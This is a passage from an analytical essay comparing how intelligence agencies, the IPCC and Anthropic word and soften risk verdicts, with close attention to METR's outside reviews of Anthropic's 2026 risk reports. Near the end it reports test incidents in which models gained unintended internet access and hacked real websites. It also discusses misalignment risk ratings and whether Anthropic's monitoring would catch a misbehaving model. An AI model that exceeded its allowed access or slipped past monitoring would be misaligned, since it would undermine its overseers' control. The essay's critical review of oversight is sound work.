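Words also lose information even when readers understand them perfectly, because forecasters can often make finer distinctions than seven steps allow. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to match common verbal scales, including the one in Directive 203. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss did not come only from extreme probabilities or short-term questions. The poets' complaint about bogus precision therefore seems to be false for questions of this kind, though it may still hold for AI catastrophes, on which forecasters get no feedback.

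The best evidence on how accurate intelligence analysts are comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a government unit's reports. Resolution and calibration were both very good. The main fault was underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

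The scores can't show why analysts hedged most where their readers cared most, though fear of blame is one possible explanation. Hedging understates a likely danger, but it doesn't always favor reassurance, because it also makes an unlikely danger look worse than it is. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of the error afterwards by shifting the forecasts away from 50%, which was possible only because the probabilities were numerical. The study can't show whether a common scale made the analysts accurate, because it had no comparison group that worked without one.

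Intelligence officials like to talk about an analyst's "batting average", the share of predictions that come true. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) shows that this is a bad measure because it rewards analysts for hiding their doubts. Suppose that in early 2012 an analyst thought Syria's president had a 60% chance of staying in power through the year, and that she earned points equal to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she simply predicted that he would stay, her expected score was 0.6. If she reported 60% and 40%, it was only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

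The Brier score reverses the incentive to claim certainty. If an analyst thinks an event is 60% likely, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. The batting average is misleading for rare disasters, because an assessor who ruled out catastrophe in every report would have a perfect record until the first one happened.

### Softening inside the rules

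Suppose an AI company or an agency adopted Directive 203's scale, and a drafter put the chance of some harm at 44%. If four reviewers each cut the estimate by 15%, it would end at 23%, and the correct term would be "unlikely" at every stage. If the report gave the number, anyone who compared the drafts could see each cut. If it gave only the term, they could see a change only when the estimate crossed into another term's range.

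It also defines "likely" without defining the events that analysts call likely. The clearest example is American analysis of foreign threats to the 2020 election. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman for analysis at ODNI, sent the Senate Intelligence Committee his findings on complaints about that work. He found that analysts were inconsistent in how they used the terms "influence" and "interference" and the confidence levels attached to them. Specialists on Russia and specialists on China were applying the same probability scale to different questions.

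Analysts who worked on Russia told Zulauf that managers had slowed or held back their reports because the administration did not receive them well. The analysts considered this suppression of intelligence that bordered on politicization. Zulauf also found that analysts who worked on China had been reluctant to describe Chinese activity as interference, and that some did not want their work to support policies they disagreed with. Policy preferences thus appeared to have softened the reporting on both countries, six years after the directive had told managers and analysts to ignore them. John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, used Zulauf's report to argue that the agencies had understated China's activity, while critics of the administration used it to argue that Ratcliffe's office had played down Russia's.

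The procedures still did more for these analysts than anyone had done for Sam Adams in 1967. The analysts had somewhere to complain, an official investigated, and within months of the events Congress received findings that embarrassed people on both sides.

Recorded dissent also worked better than it had over Iraq. Under the directive, analysts should tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The public version of ODNI's assessment of the 2020 election, published in March 2021, included a minority view. Most of the agencies had high confidence that China had not tried to change the result, but the national intelligence officer for cyber issues had moderate confidence that China had taken some steps against President Trump's re-election. Readers could see what the disagreement was about without waiting for a leak or an inquiry.

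Even when a report includes a dissent, it may give it little space. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that in the classified 2002 estimate on Iraq, 42 paragraphs supported the main judgment before a two-paragraph text box raised doubts about the nuclear program. They write that both the objection and the difference in emphasis were impossible to miss. They also think that analysts' training encourages this imbalance, because one standard textbook tells them to rank hypotheses by credibility and concentrate on the most credible ones. An analyst who follows that advice when assessing a dangerous technology will spend most of the report on scenarios in which no harm occurs.

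### Who enforces the standards?

ODNI staff evaluate hundreds of finished reports against the nine rules, survey thousands of analysts every year and report the results to Congress. The ombudsman hears complaints in confidence and can open an inquiry, although analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The ombudsman holds no other post at ODNI but reports to the deputy director for mission integration, who is also responsible for applying the standards across the agencies.

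Curlee calls this arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". She wants Congress to give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections, including advance written notice of any removal and direct access to the oversight committees. Zulauf's report is some evidence against her view, since he criticized the handling of intelligence under a director who was still in office. But it also supports her concern, because his work then depended on one official being willing to send bad news to Congress two weeks before a change of administration.

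Her other criticism is harder to answer. The directive binds analysts, but it does not stop their leaders from suppressing their work, and the director of national intelligence can rewrite it. Nobody seems to have rewritten it so far. In July 2026 ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 203. A list kept by FAS, a research group that collects government documents, recorded amendments to other directives in 2025 but none to this one. This is good evidence but not proof, because the FAS list omits some earlier technical changes. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* also observed that the laws had stayed the same while the administration removed senior staff and reorganized offices.

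The ombudsman's place in the hierarchy has not visibly changed either. But Will Ruger, the deputy director for mission integration and the official above the ombudsman, went on administrative leave in June 2026 at his superiors' direction, according to three former officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It was unclear whether anyone would replace him. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, denied that "mass firings" were under way and said only a handful of front-office staff were leaving.

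Leaders can also use the standards against analysts. In February 2026 Ratcliffe, by then director of the CIA, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports from the previous decade. The CIA (2026) announced that the reports had failed to meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration. A presidential advisory board had picked them out from hundreds, and Ratcliffe's deputy led an internal review that supported the board's findings. The agency released redacted versions of three reports, which covered women's role in recruiting for violent white extremism, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

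Curlee says that Ratcliffe offered no evidence. Some of the 19 reports may well have been poor work, and an agency that never withdrew a bad report would be worse. But outsiders can examine only three of them, and the announcement doesn't explain which rule each report broke. Curlee proposes that any recall carry a written rationale, go to the intelligence committees and preserve dissents. That would let Congress tell a correction from a purge. There is a similar dispute over the CIA's review of the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Wiggins (2025) reports that the assessment's main author, now retired, responded that no superior had interfered with the findings on Russia and that the review was a political move.

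These rules apply only to reports that get written, and analysts who remember the dismissals of 2025 may avoid writing some. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters that there was "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write on controversial subjects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. His party was preparing to investigate the administration, so he had a reason to put it strongly. Evaluators could not tell whether he is right by grading finished reports.

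## Can the IPCC's confidence language and approval process serve as a model?

Directive 203 applies to analysts but not to the leaders who edit or shelve their work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988, openly includes political leaders in the editing. Its member governments (194 by 2010) nominate authors and negotiate the wording of each summary in front of the scientists who drafted it. More than a thousand scientists volunteer to review published research in three working groups, on the physical climate, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it.

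### From evidence to likelihood

In the IPCC's fourth assessment (2007), each working group expressed uncertainty in its own way. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them a common procedure, which the IPCC kept for its sixth assessment.

A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It also rates the agreement as low, medium or high. It may then use these ratings to assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same evidence. In 2007 "high confidence" meant about an eight in ten chance of being correct. Since 2010 confidence has described only how well founded a finding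 is, not the probability that it is correct.

The authors add a likelihood only where the evidence allows one. If scientists barely understand a process, the authors report only the evidence and agreement. If scientists know the direction of a change or its rough size, the authors add a confidence level where they can. They may attach a likelihood to a range of values. If they can work out the probability of an event, they report it, which implies high or very high confidence.

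| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap far more than Directive 203's, so an outcome with a 0.5% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" all at once. Other institutions also define the terms differently. "Very unlikely" means 0–10% to the IPCC but 5–20% in American intelligence, so a CIA analyst would call a 15% danger "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely". Where the evidence supports a precise range, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give the range instead of the term.

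The 2007 summary on impacts, for example, stated with high confidence that in some African countries yields from rain-fed farming could fall "by up to 50% by 2020". Under the procedure, the evidence for this claim would count as limited, because it came from a small number of unpublished studies. If the authors judged the agreement to be medium, they would normally report only "limited evidence, medium agreement", because they would have neither robust evidence nor high agreement. They could not add a likelihood, since nobody knew the size of the effect well enough. They would also have to assess the certainty of the change in climate separately from the certainty of its effect on crops.

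The words "up to" are also a problem, because a fall of 1% in a single country would make the sentence true. By contrast, the 2007 report called it "very likely" that the Northern Hemisphere was warmer in the second half of the 20th century than in any other 50-year period of the last 500 years. That sentence specifies a quantity, a period and a comparison, so it makes sense to give it a probability.

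Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that teams converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates stay too close to earlier versions. To counter this, they suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion. Every key finding also needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors used the evidence to reach their rating.

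### The glacier error

Critics disputed several claims in the 2007 reports, including the African one. The most notorious error was a statement that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. In March 2010, the United Nations and the IPCC responded to the criticism by asking the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked.

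The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) traced that statement through the drafts. Its source was a report by the campaign group WWF. The next sentence in the draft predicted that the glaciers would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in 2035, and one expert reviewer pointed out the contradiction. Another cited research showing that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The chapter's authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers, and left the text unchanged. India's government objected to the "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary and asked them to cite a source or delete it. The authors reworded and shortened that part of the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

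This error exaggerated the danger, and a government with an interest in the answer was among those who questioned it. Reviewers had found the weakness, but nobody had made the authors respond properly, so the council wanted the editors who oversee each chapter's review to use their authority to require proper responses. The IPCC replied in October 2010 with guidance on the editors' role, a proposed protocol for correcting errors, and a draft of the new rules on uncertainty.

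The council also found that authors had attached high confidence to statements too vague to be wrong. One statement, rated very high confidence, was that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts of climate change". A developer could do the same by expressing high confidence that its model poses no "significant" additional risk, without defining "significant". The council recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes supported by enough evidence. The earlier rules had already limited the confidence scale to findings with much evidence and high agreement, but they were ignored in the African claim.

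### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some saw only the verbal terms, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. Without numbers in the sentences, 53% of the estimates fell outside the official range, and access to the table helped only a little. Putting the numerical ranges in the sentences lowered the share to 41%.

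Readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50% than their official definitions. The median interpretation of "very unlikely" was 33% when the term appeared without numbers and 17% when it appeared with them, though the official maximum is 10%. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers may have misunderstood the low terms partly because the researchers used double negatives. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, for example by saying that heat waves will *not* become more frequent.

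A 2014 study by Budescu and three colleagues found the same pattern among almost 11,000 respondents across 17 languages. In Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, the share of readers who understood "very unlikely" as intended rose from 16% to 32% when its numerical range was printed beside it. For "very likely", the share rose from 19% to 37%. Across four terms, it rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The 40% is well below the 66% that Wintle and colleagues achieved with Directive 203's terms.

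Readers tend to interpret probability terms as closer to 50% than intended, so likely dangers sound less likely and unlikely ones more likely. Budescu would redefine the terms to match ordinary usage. He calculates that this would raise the share of correct readings in British and Australian samples from 26% to about 40%. But it would also widen the ranges at the extremes, where an assessor of catastrophic risks needs finer distinctions. Printing the probability as a number avoids this trade-off.

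A term can also affect readers in ways unrelated to the probability it conveys. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, participants took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 19%. Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read the other phrase. Those who read "unlikely" were also about twice as likely to think that the scientist disagreed with colleagues (48% against 22%). "The likelihood is low" also drew attention to reasons against the event. The effect on behavior is less clear. In an earlier computer game, fewer people fled a landslide described as "unlikely" than one described as having "a small probability", but in one of the new experiments the wording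 did not affect how concerned people felt.

### Line by line

The scientists draft a summary for policymakers, and government delegates negotiate it line by line until all accept it. The lead authors and the working group's co-chairs can reject changes they think contradict the chapters. Governments also accept the full report but do not negotiate its chapters line by line, and material they cut from the summary stays in the chapters. According to the InterAcademy Council, these meetings commonly end with an all-night session, which favors large delegations and people with more stamina.

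In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on limiting climate change (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014*, 2014). Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the authors, said the delegates deleted nearly 75% of a section on international climate negotiations (Clark, *IPCC SPM report was greatly watered down*, Financial Times, 2014). Stavins published his letter of complaint to the working group's co-chairs in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014).

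Governments also cut material about responsibility for emissions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, compared the summary with a leaked draft and found that governments had removed figures and text that sorted countries by income. Developing countries objected to graphs of emission trends because they feared industrialized countries would use them to reopen the debate over who should bear the burden, according to newspaper reports quoted in The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary*. The graphs remained in the full report. Third World Resurgence, a magazine that takes the side of developing countries, noted that the same governments were negotiating a climate agreement for 2015, which may explain why they treated the summary as part of the bargaining.

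These cuts softened the summary by narrowing its scope. When delegates met to approve the physical science summary in 2021, they argued about certainty itself. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, reproduces parts of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement that humans had warmed the climate. Delegates kept the idea that the warming was unequivocal but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", where the authors considered human-caused warming a fact. Germany pressed for more certainty, asking why the authors called it "virtually certain" rather than a fact that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors answered that natural variation could temporarily hide the difference.

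Saudi delegates repeatedly challenged sentences that lacked a term from the official scales. Terms designed to make assessments precise became a way to obstruct them, because the challenges slowed the meeting and cast doubt on findings that were hard to quantify.

### Does the need for consensus soften the findings?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2012) that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". They cite several features of global warming that assessments had under-predicted, especially assessments by the IPCC's working group on physical science, even though sceptics had accused the scientists of alarmism. They attribute the under-prediction more to scientists' habits of restraint than to orders from governments.

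The IPCC's process may give extreme outcomes too little weight. In 2007 the IPCC left the rapid flow of polar ice out of its sea-level assessment because it did not understand that flow well enough. It disclosed the omission, but a sea wall built to the published range would have had no allowance for the flow. The InterAcademy Council noted that informal discussions aimed at consensus often give extreme outcomes less weight than formal methods of questioning experts do.

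However, a list of under-predictions cannot establish a general bias, since even a well-calibrated assessor would guess too low on some questions. Testing for bias requires scoring all the predictions together. The best-known errors in the work on impacts, about glaciers and African farming, overstated the harm. A Dutch government agency found that the 2007 summary on impacts focused more on harmful effects than the chapters did, and that governments had agreed to this focus. "Least drama" therefore seems to describe the IPCC's physical science better than its work as a whole.

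Studies of the IPCC's wording do not settle this question. Authors used more of the official terms, and a wider variety of them, in the fifth assessment than in the fourth, and use rose again in the special reports that followed. Juanchich and colleagues counted 26 uses of "likely" for each "unlikely" in the sixth assessment. Authors may be neglecting improbable dangers, but a writer can express the same finding by calling a large rise unlikely or a smaller one likely. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

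Government approval may add to any caution the scientists already have, because every government must agree to the summary and each can remove what it dislikes. Some respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire feared political interference, and the council answered that governments with different agendas might cancel each other out. That would be true if the summary averaged their views rather than requiring unanimity. If each of 107 delegations independently had a 1% chance of blocking a particular sentence, that sentence would survive only 34% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁷). The authors can stop governments from inserting something false, but they have much less power to prevent deletions, which rarely contradict the chapters. Janzwood reports that authors may also leave out a finding in advance because they expect a fight over it, and nobody watching the negotiation would see that omission.

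Defenders of the process reply that governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved. Saudi Arabia accepted the 2021 statement on human influence after arguing against it, so its diplomats could not easily dismiss it later as other countries' opinion. But a government can approve a finding and then do nothing about it. It is also hard to tell how much of the reports' influence comes from the approval rather than the science.

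How much the approval process weakens a summary seems to depend on the subject. Governments removed a great deal about who emits and how countries cooperate, but they left the central finding on warming nearly intact. The evidence for that finding was overwhelming, and the authors stood firm. A finding is less likely to survive if it is uncertain or blames a government that takes part in the approval. At least anyone can see the softening by comparing the summary with the chapters, whereas readers of the CIA's white paper on Iraq could not do this until the underlying intelligence was declassified.

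### What does not carry over to AI

IPCC authors review studies that others have carried out, often over decades. When a developer releases an AI model, there may be only its system card and a few outside tests to review. Even in climate policy, where research is plentiful, the procedure for rating confidence has needed more work. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, 2026) bases confidence ratings on systematic reviews that combine many studies, and no such reviews can exist for a newly released model.

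Under the IPCC's 2010 procedure, the evidence on most catastrophic AI risks would count as limited, and assessors could not state a likelihood. Anthropic's February verdict of "low risk" from novel weapons would break this rule. The rule would prevent some false reassurance, but it would leave the people deciding on a release without an estimate, and they might treat the missing number as zero. AI assessors would do better to give a number with a wide range and label the evidence as weak.

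The IPCC is also slow. Governments approved its last full report on the physical science in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Outside experts reviewed the first draft of the next one from August to October 2026, in the first of several rounds of review (IPCC, 2026). Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and even that may be too slow for a model already in internal use.

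Secrecy makes it harder to trace findings to their evidence and to check a report's summary against its chapters. A reader can follow a climate finding back through the chapter to published papers, but in an AI risk report the trail may end at a redaction. Some redactions are justified, since nobody should publish the details of how a model helped to design a pathogen, but the public cannot tell those from redactions that spare the company embarrassment.

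The largest difference between the IPCC and an AI company is who writes and approves the text. The InterAcademy Council worried about IPCC authors who work for a government and must contradict its delegate. At an AI company, all the authors work for the organization they are assessing, and its chief executive approves the result. The rating for agreement also means less when the authors share an employer, a set of tests and a stake in the launch. In the IPCC, Germany can oppose Saudi Arabia, but a company's executives mostly gain from the same verdict. An international panel on AI could include opposing interests, though it would still depend on developers for much of its evidence.

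A developer could still adopt two of the IPCC's practices without more published research or less secrecy. It could have each assessor write down an estimate before the team meets, and give the authors the right to reject any change to the summary that the full report does not support.

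## How have AI companies' risk verdicts held up when outsiders checked them?

METR, a nonprofit, has done the best-documented outside checks of an AI company's risk verdicts, in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR staff have since reviewed parts of both risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026. The reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's verdicts but found fault with the reasoning behind them.

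A risk report may be faulty because the assessors softened it, lacked a fact, or read ambiguous evidence in a way that other informed people would not. Outsiders can seldom tell which from the public text, because that depends on what the assessors knew at the time. METR's reviews are especially useful because its staff also saw some of the private material.

### The survey behind "very low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". The company worries that AI systems able to do scientists' work could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous goals could do enormous harm with technology they helped develop. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to fully automating AI research, Anthropic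 concluded that a catastrophe of this kind was very unlikely.

Anthropic's automated tests gave this argument little support. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could rule out that a model was as good as an entry-level researcher only if it scored below 0.6. Anthropic's plots of how fast its models were improving suggested steady progress, but the company had "low confidence" in them. As METR observed, the verdict therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

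In the survey, 16 people judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could. But the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered estimates of both 0.1% and 45%. The published result would have been the same if all 16 had put the chance at 45%.

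A model that can replace a junior researcher is still several steps from causing a catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe could be tiny even if the chance of replacement were 45%. But Anthropic did not estimate how likely those further steps were, which it needed to do to get from the survey to "very low".

Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had since become more doubtful about the model. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not answer.

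Following up only with the people who gave alarming answers biases a survey even if nobody pressures them. If a quarter of the staff had misread the question, about three of the eleven reassuring answers and one of the five alarming ones would have been mistakes, and Anthropic could have corrected only the alarming one through its follow-up messages. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though METR's reviewers read only summaries of the messages.

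The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title named the safety level at issue, and the table containing the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. The reviewers considered these problems minor and were more concerned that staff might be poor judges, because METR's own controlled trials had made the reviewers doubt that people can tell how much AI changes their work. Respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

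Anthropic's published summary also left out the word "modest". Staff had doubted that modest improvements would turn the model into a researcher, but without that word, a reader could think they doubted that any improvements would. This omission and the miscounted answer both count as softening because they made the survey sound more reassuring than it was. They look more like carelessness than concealment, since Anthropic had described the five follow-ups in the model's system card, and METR learned about the missing answer because the company disclosed it.

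A larger problem was that a model could bring about what Anthropic feared without fully automating research. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed without argument that models would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. The reviewers thought this was probably right but wanted evidence.

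Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its reviewers relied on METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. They wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the original report if they had had nothing else to go on. Anthropic was right, but much of the evidence for its verdict appeared after the model's release. One correct verdict is also a poor reason to trust the method, because a far more capable model would have passed the same survey as long as the staff put its chance of replacing a researcher at 49%.

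METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. This is sensible because a corrected report shows how a company responds to criticism, but not how accurate the report was when people first relied on it. The review took seven weeks and ended on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review applied to.

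### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research. A model would now reach it if automation doubled the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI contributed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the August document, explains that the company treats a doubling as a possible early warning and most fears a runaway process equivalent to scaling up AI development between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. The new threshold covers the partial automation that METR had found missing in February. It is also numerical, so outsiders with the right data can check whether Anthropic has reached it.

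In the public text of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The text it kept private was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private text that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

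If the estimate was more likely too high than too low, the chance that the true speed-up exceeded a factor of two was below 50%. If Anthropic's staff had put that chance at 35%, they would have thought there was a 65% chance that the speed-up was under two, which an intelligence analyst following Directive 203 would call "likely". Anthropic told the public "not yet", as though it had measured the speed-up and found it too small.

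The number is easier to defend than the sentence. Anthropic's threshold counts only the speed-up from AI, and research can also speed up for other reasons, such as hiring. METR later estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in October. If the overall pace had doubled by then, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, short of the doubling that the threshold requires. The overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to account for a doubling.

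Informed people could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If Brinsa's account is accurate, omitting the doubt was still softening, because the authors had written the doubt down and it would have changed what a reader believed. A company can reasonably keep a technical indicator secret, but it is harder to see what a competitor would gain from learning that Anthropic was unsure.

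In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the models become dangerous.

Anthropic's own measurements of Model 2, its strongest internal model, were hard to reconcile. On CoBench, the test built from faults its engineers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8%, well above Mythos 5's 50.3% but far short of the 85% the company expects from a model able to replace its research staff. On a composite index of benchmark scores, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the abilities of a model meant for internal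 work. An assessor could reassure readers by citing the index or alarm them by citing CoBench.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

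The estimate depends heavily on the method, according to Brinsa and to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmarks, under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
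| Benchmarks, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 |

The interval around 1.9 covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later increase look larger than it is. But Brinsa reports that, given the newest unreleased models, a lasting change in the trend looked more likely than a single jump.

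The employees' figure of 12, from informal polls on Slack, measures something else. People may write code much faster and still wait as long for a training run to finish, or try ten ideas in a week and find that none work. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modeled how well an increase in code output indicates faster research. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, researchers who spend half their time on it could at most double their useful output, even if AI wrote all their code instantly. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

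Journalists and commentators made METR's estimate sound firmer than it was. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It didn't mention the estimate's wide range or that it applied to well-specified tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz gave the range, but he also wrote that by a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might be less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong. METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that is only weak evidence that recursive self-improvement will arrive by a particular date.

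Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's public statement in August would have been more accurate if it had been as frank about this.

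In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, so the filing doesn't prove that the August statement was false. But the announcement came within three months of that statement, so anyone who had taken "not yet" to mean that the threshold was far off was wrong.

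### Ratings that Anthropic raised itself

The August report also revised one of February's verdicts. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because classifiers blocked dangerous exchanges. But those classifiers were not running on contractors' platforms then, because February fell within the eleven-month gap that The Next Web reported. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has now raised its rating of the February risk to "low".

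How much the gap mattered depends on how likely the roughly 50,000 contractors were to misuse a model. If one person in a million would try to make a weapon with a model's help, there was about a 5% chance that the group included such a person, rising to 39% if the figure is one in 100,000. Anyone who tried would still have had to succeed, so the chance of an attack was much lower.

If nobody at Anthropic knew about the gap in February, the verdict was an honest error, but someone could have avoided it by checking whether the filters were on. Outside reviewers might also have missed the gap, because METR's review of the February report did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

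Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". It divides this risk into parts and estimates each from the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This is a good structure, but the values Anthropic gives are mostly words rather than numbers. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment across a broad range of their behavior, and considers catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

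The combined probability these phrases imply depends heavily on the scale used to interpret them. In American intelligence, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. If "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards would contain the misalignment, the chance that it exists and they would not contain it is 2–8%. On the IPCC's scale, where "very unlikely" means 0–10%, that chance is 0–4%. The risk of catastrophe would be lower, since not all such misalignment would lead to one. Anthropic surely has smaller numbers in mind, but its wording doesn't specify any.

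Anthropic wrote that its claims supported a verdict of "very low" but that it chose "low" out of caution, because its uncertainty had increased. Mowshowitz objects that the company had already rated one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so "very low" could describe only the risk from accidental misalignment. He would call the overall risk "medium", but concedes that nobody has strictly defined these terms.

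He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. In one set of tests, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, begun after similar trouble at OpenAI. The company's case for low risk depends on its monitoring catching dangerous behavior, so the late discovery is direct evidence against part of that case. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model pursuing a catastrophic plan would probably leave more traces than one that briefly reached a website.

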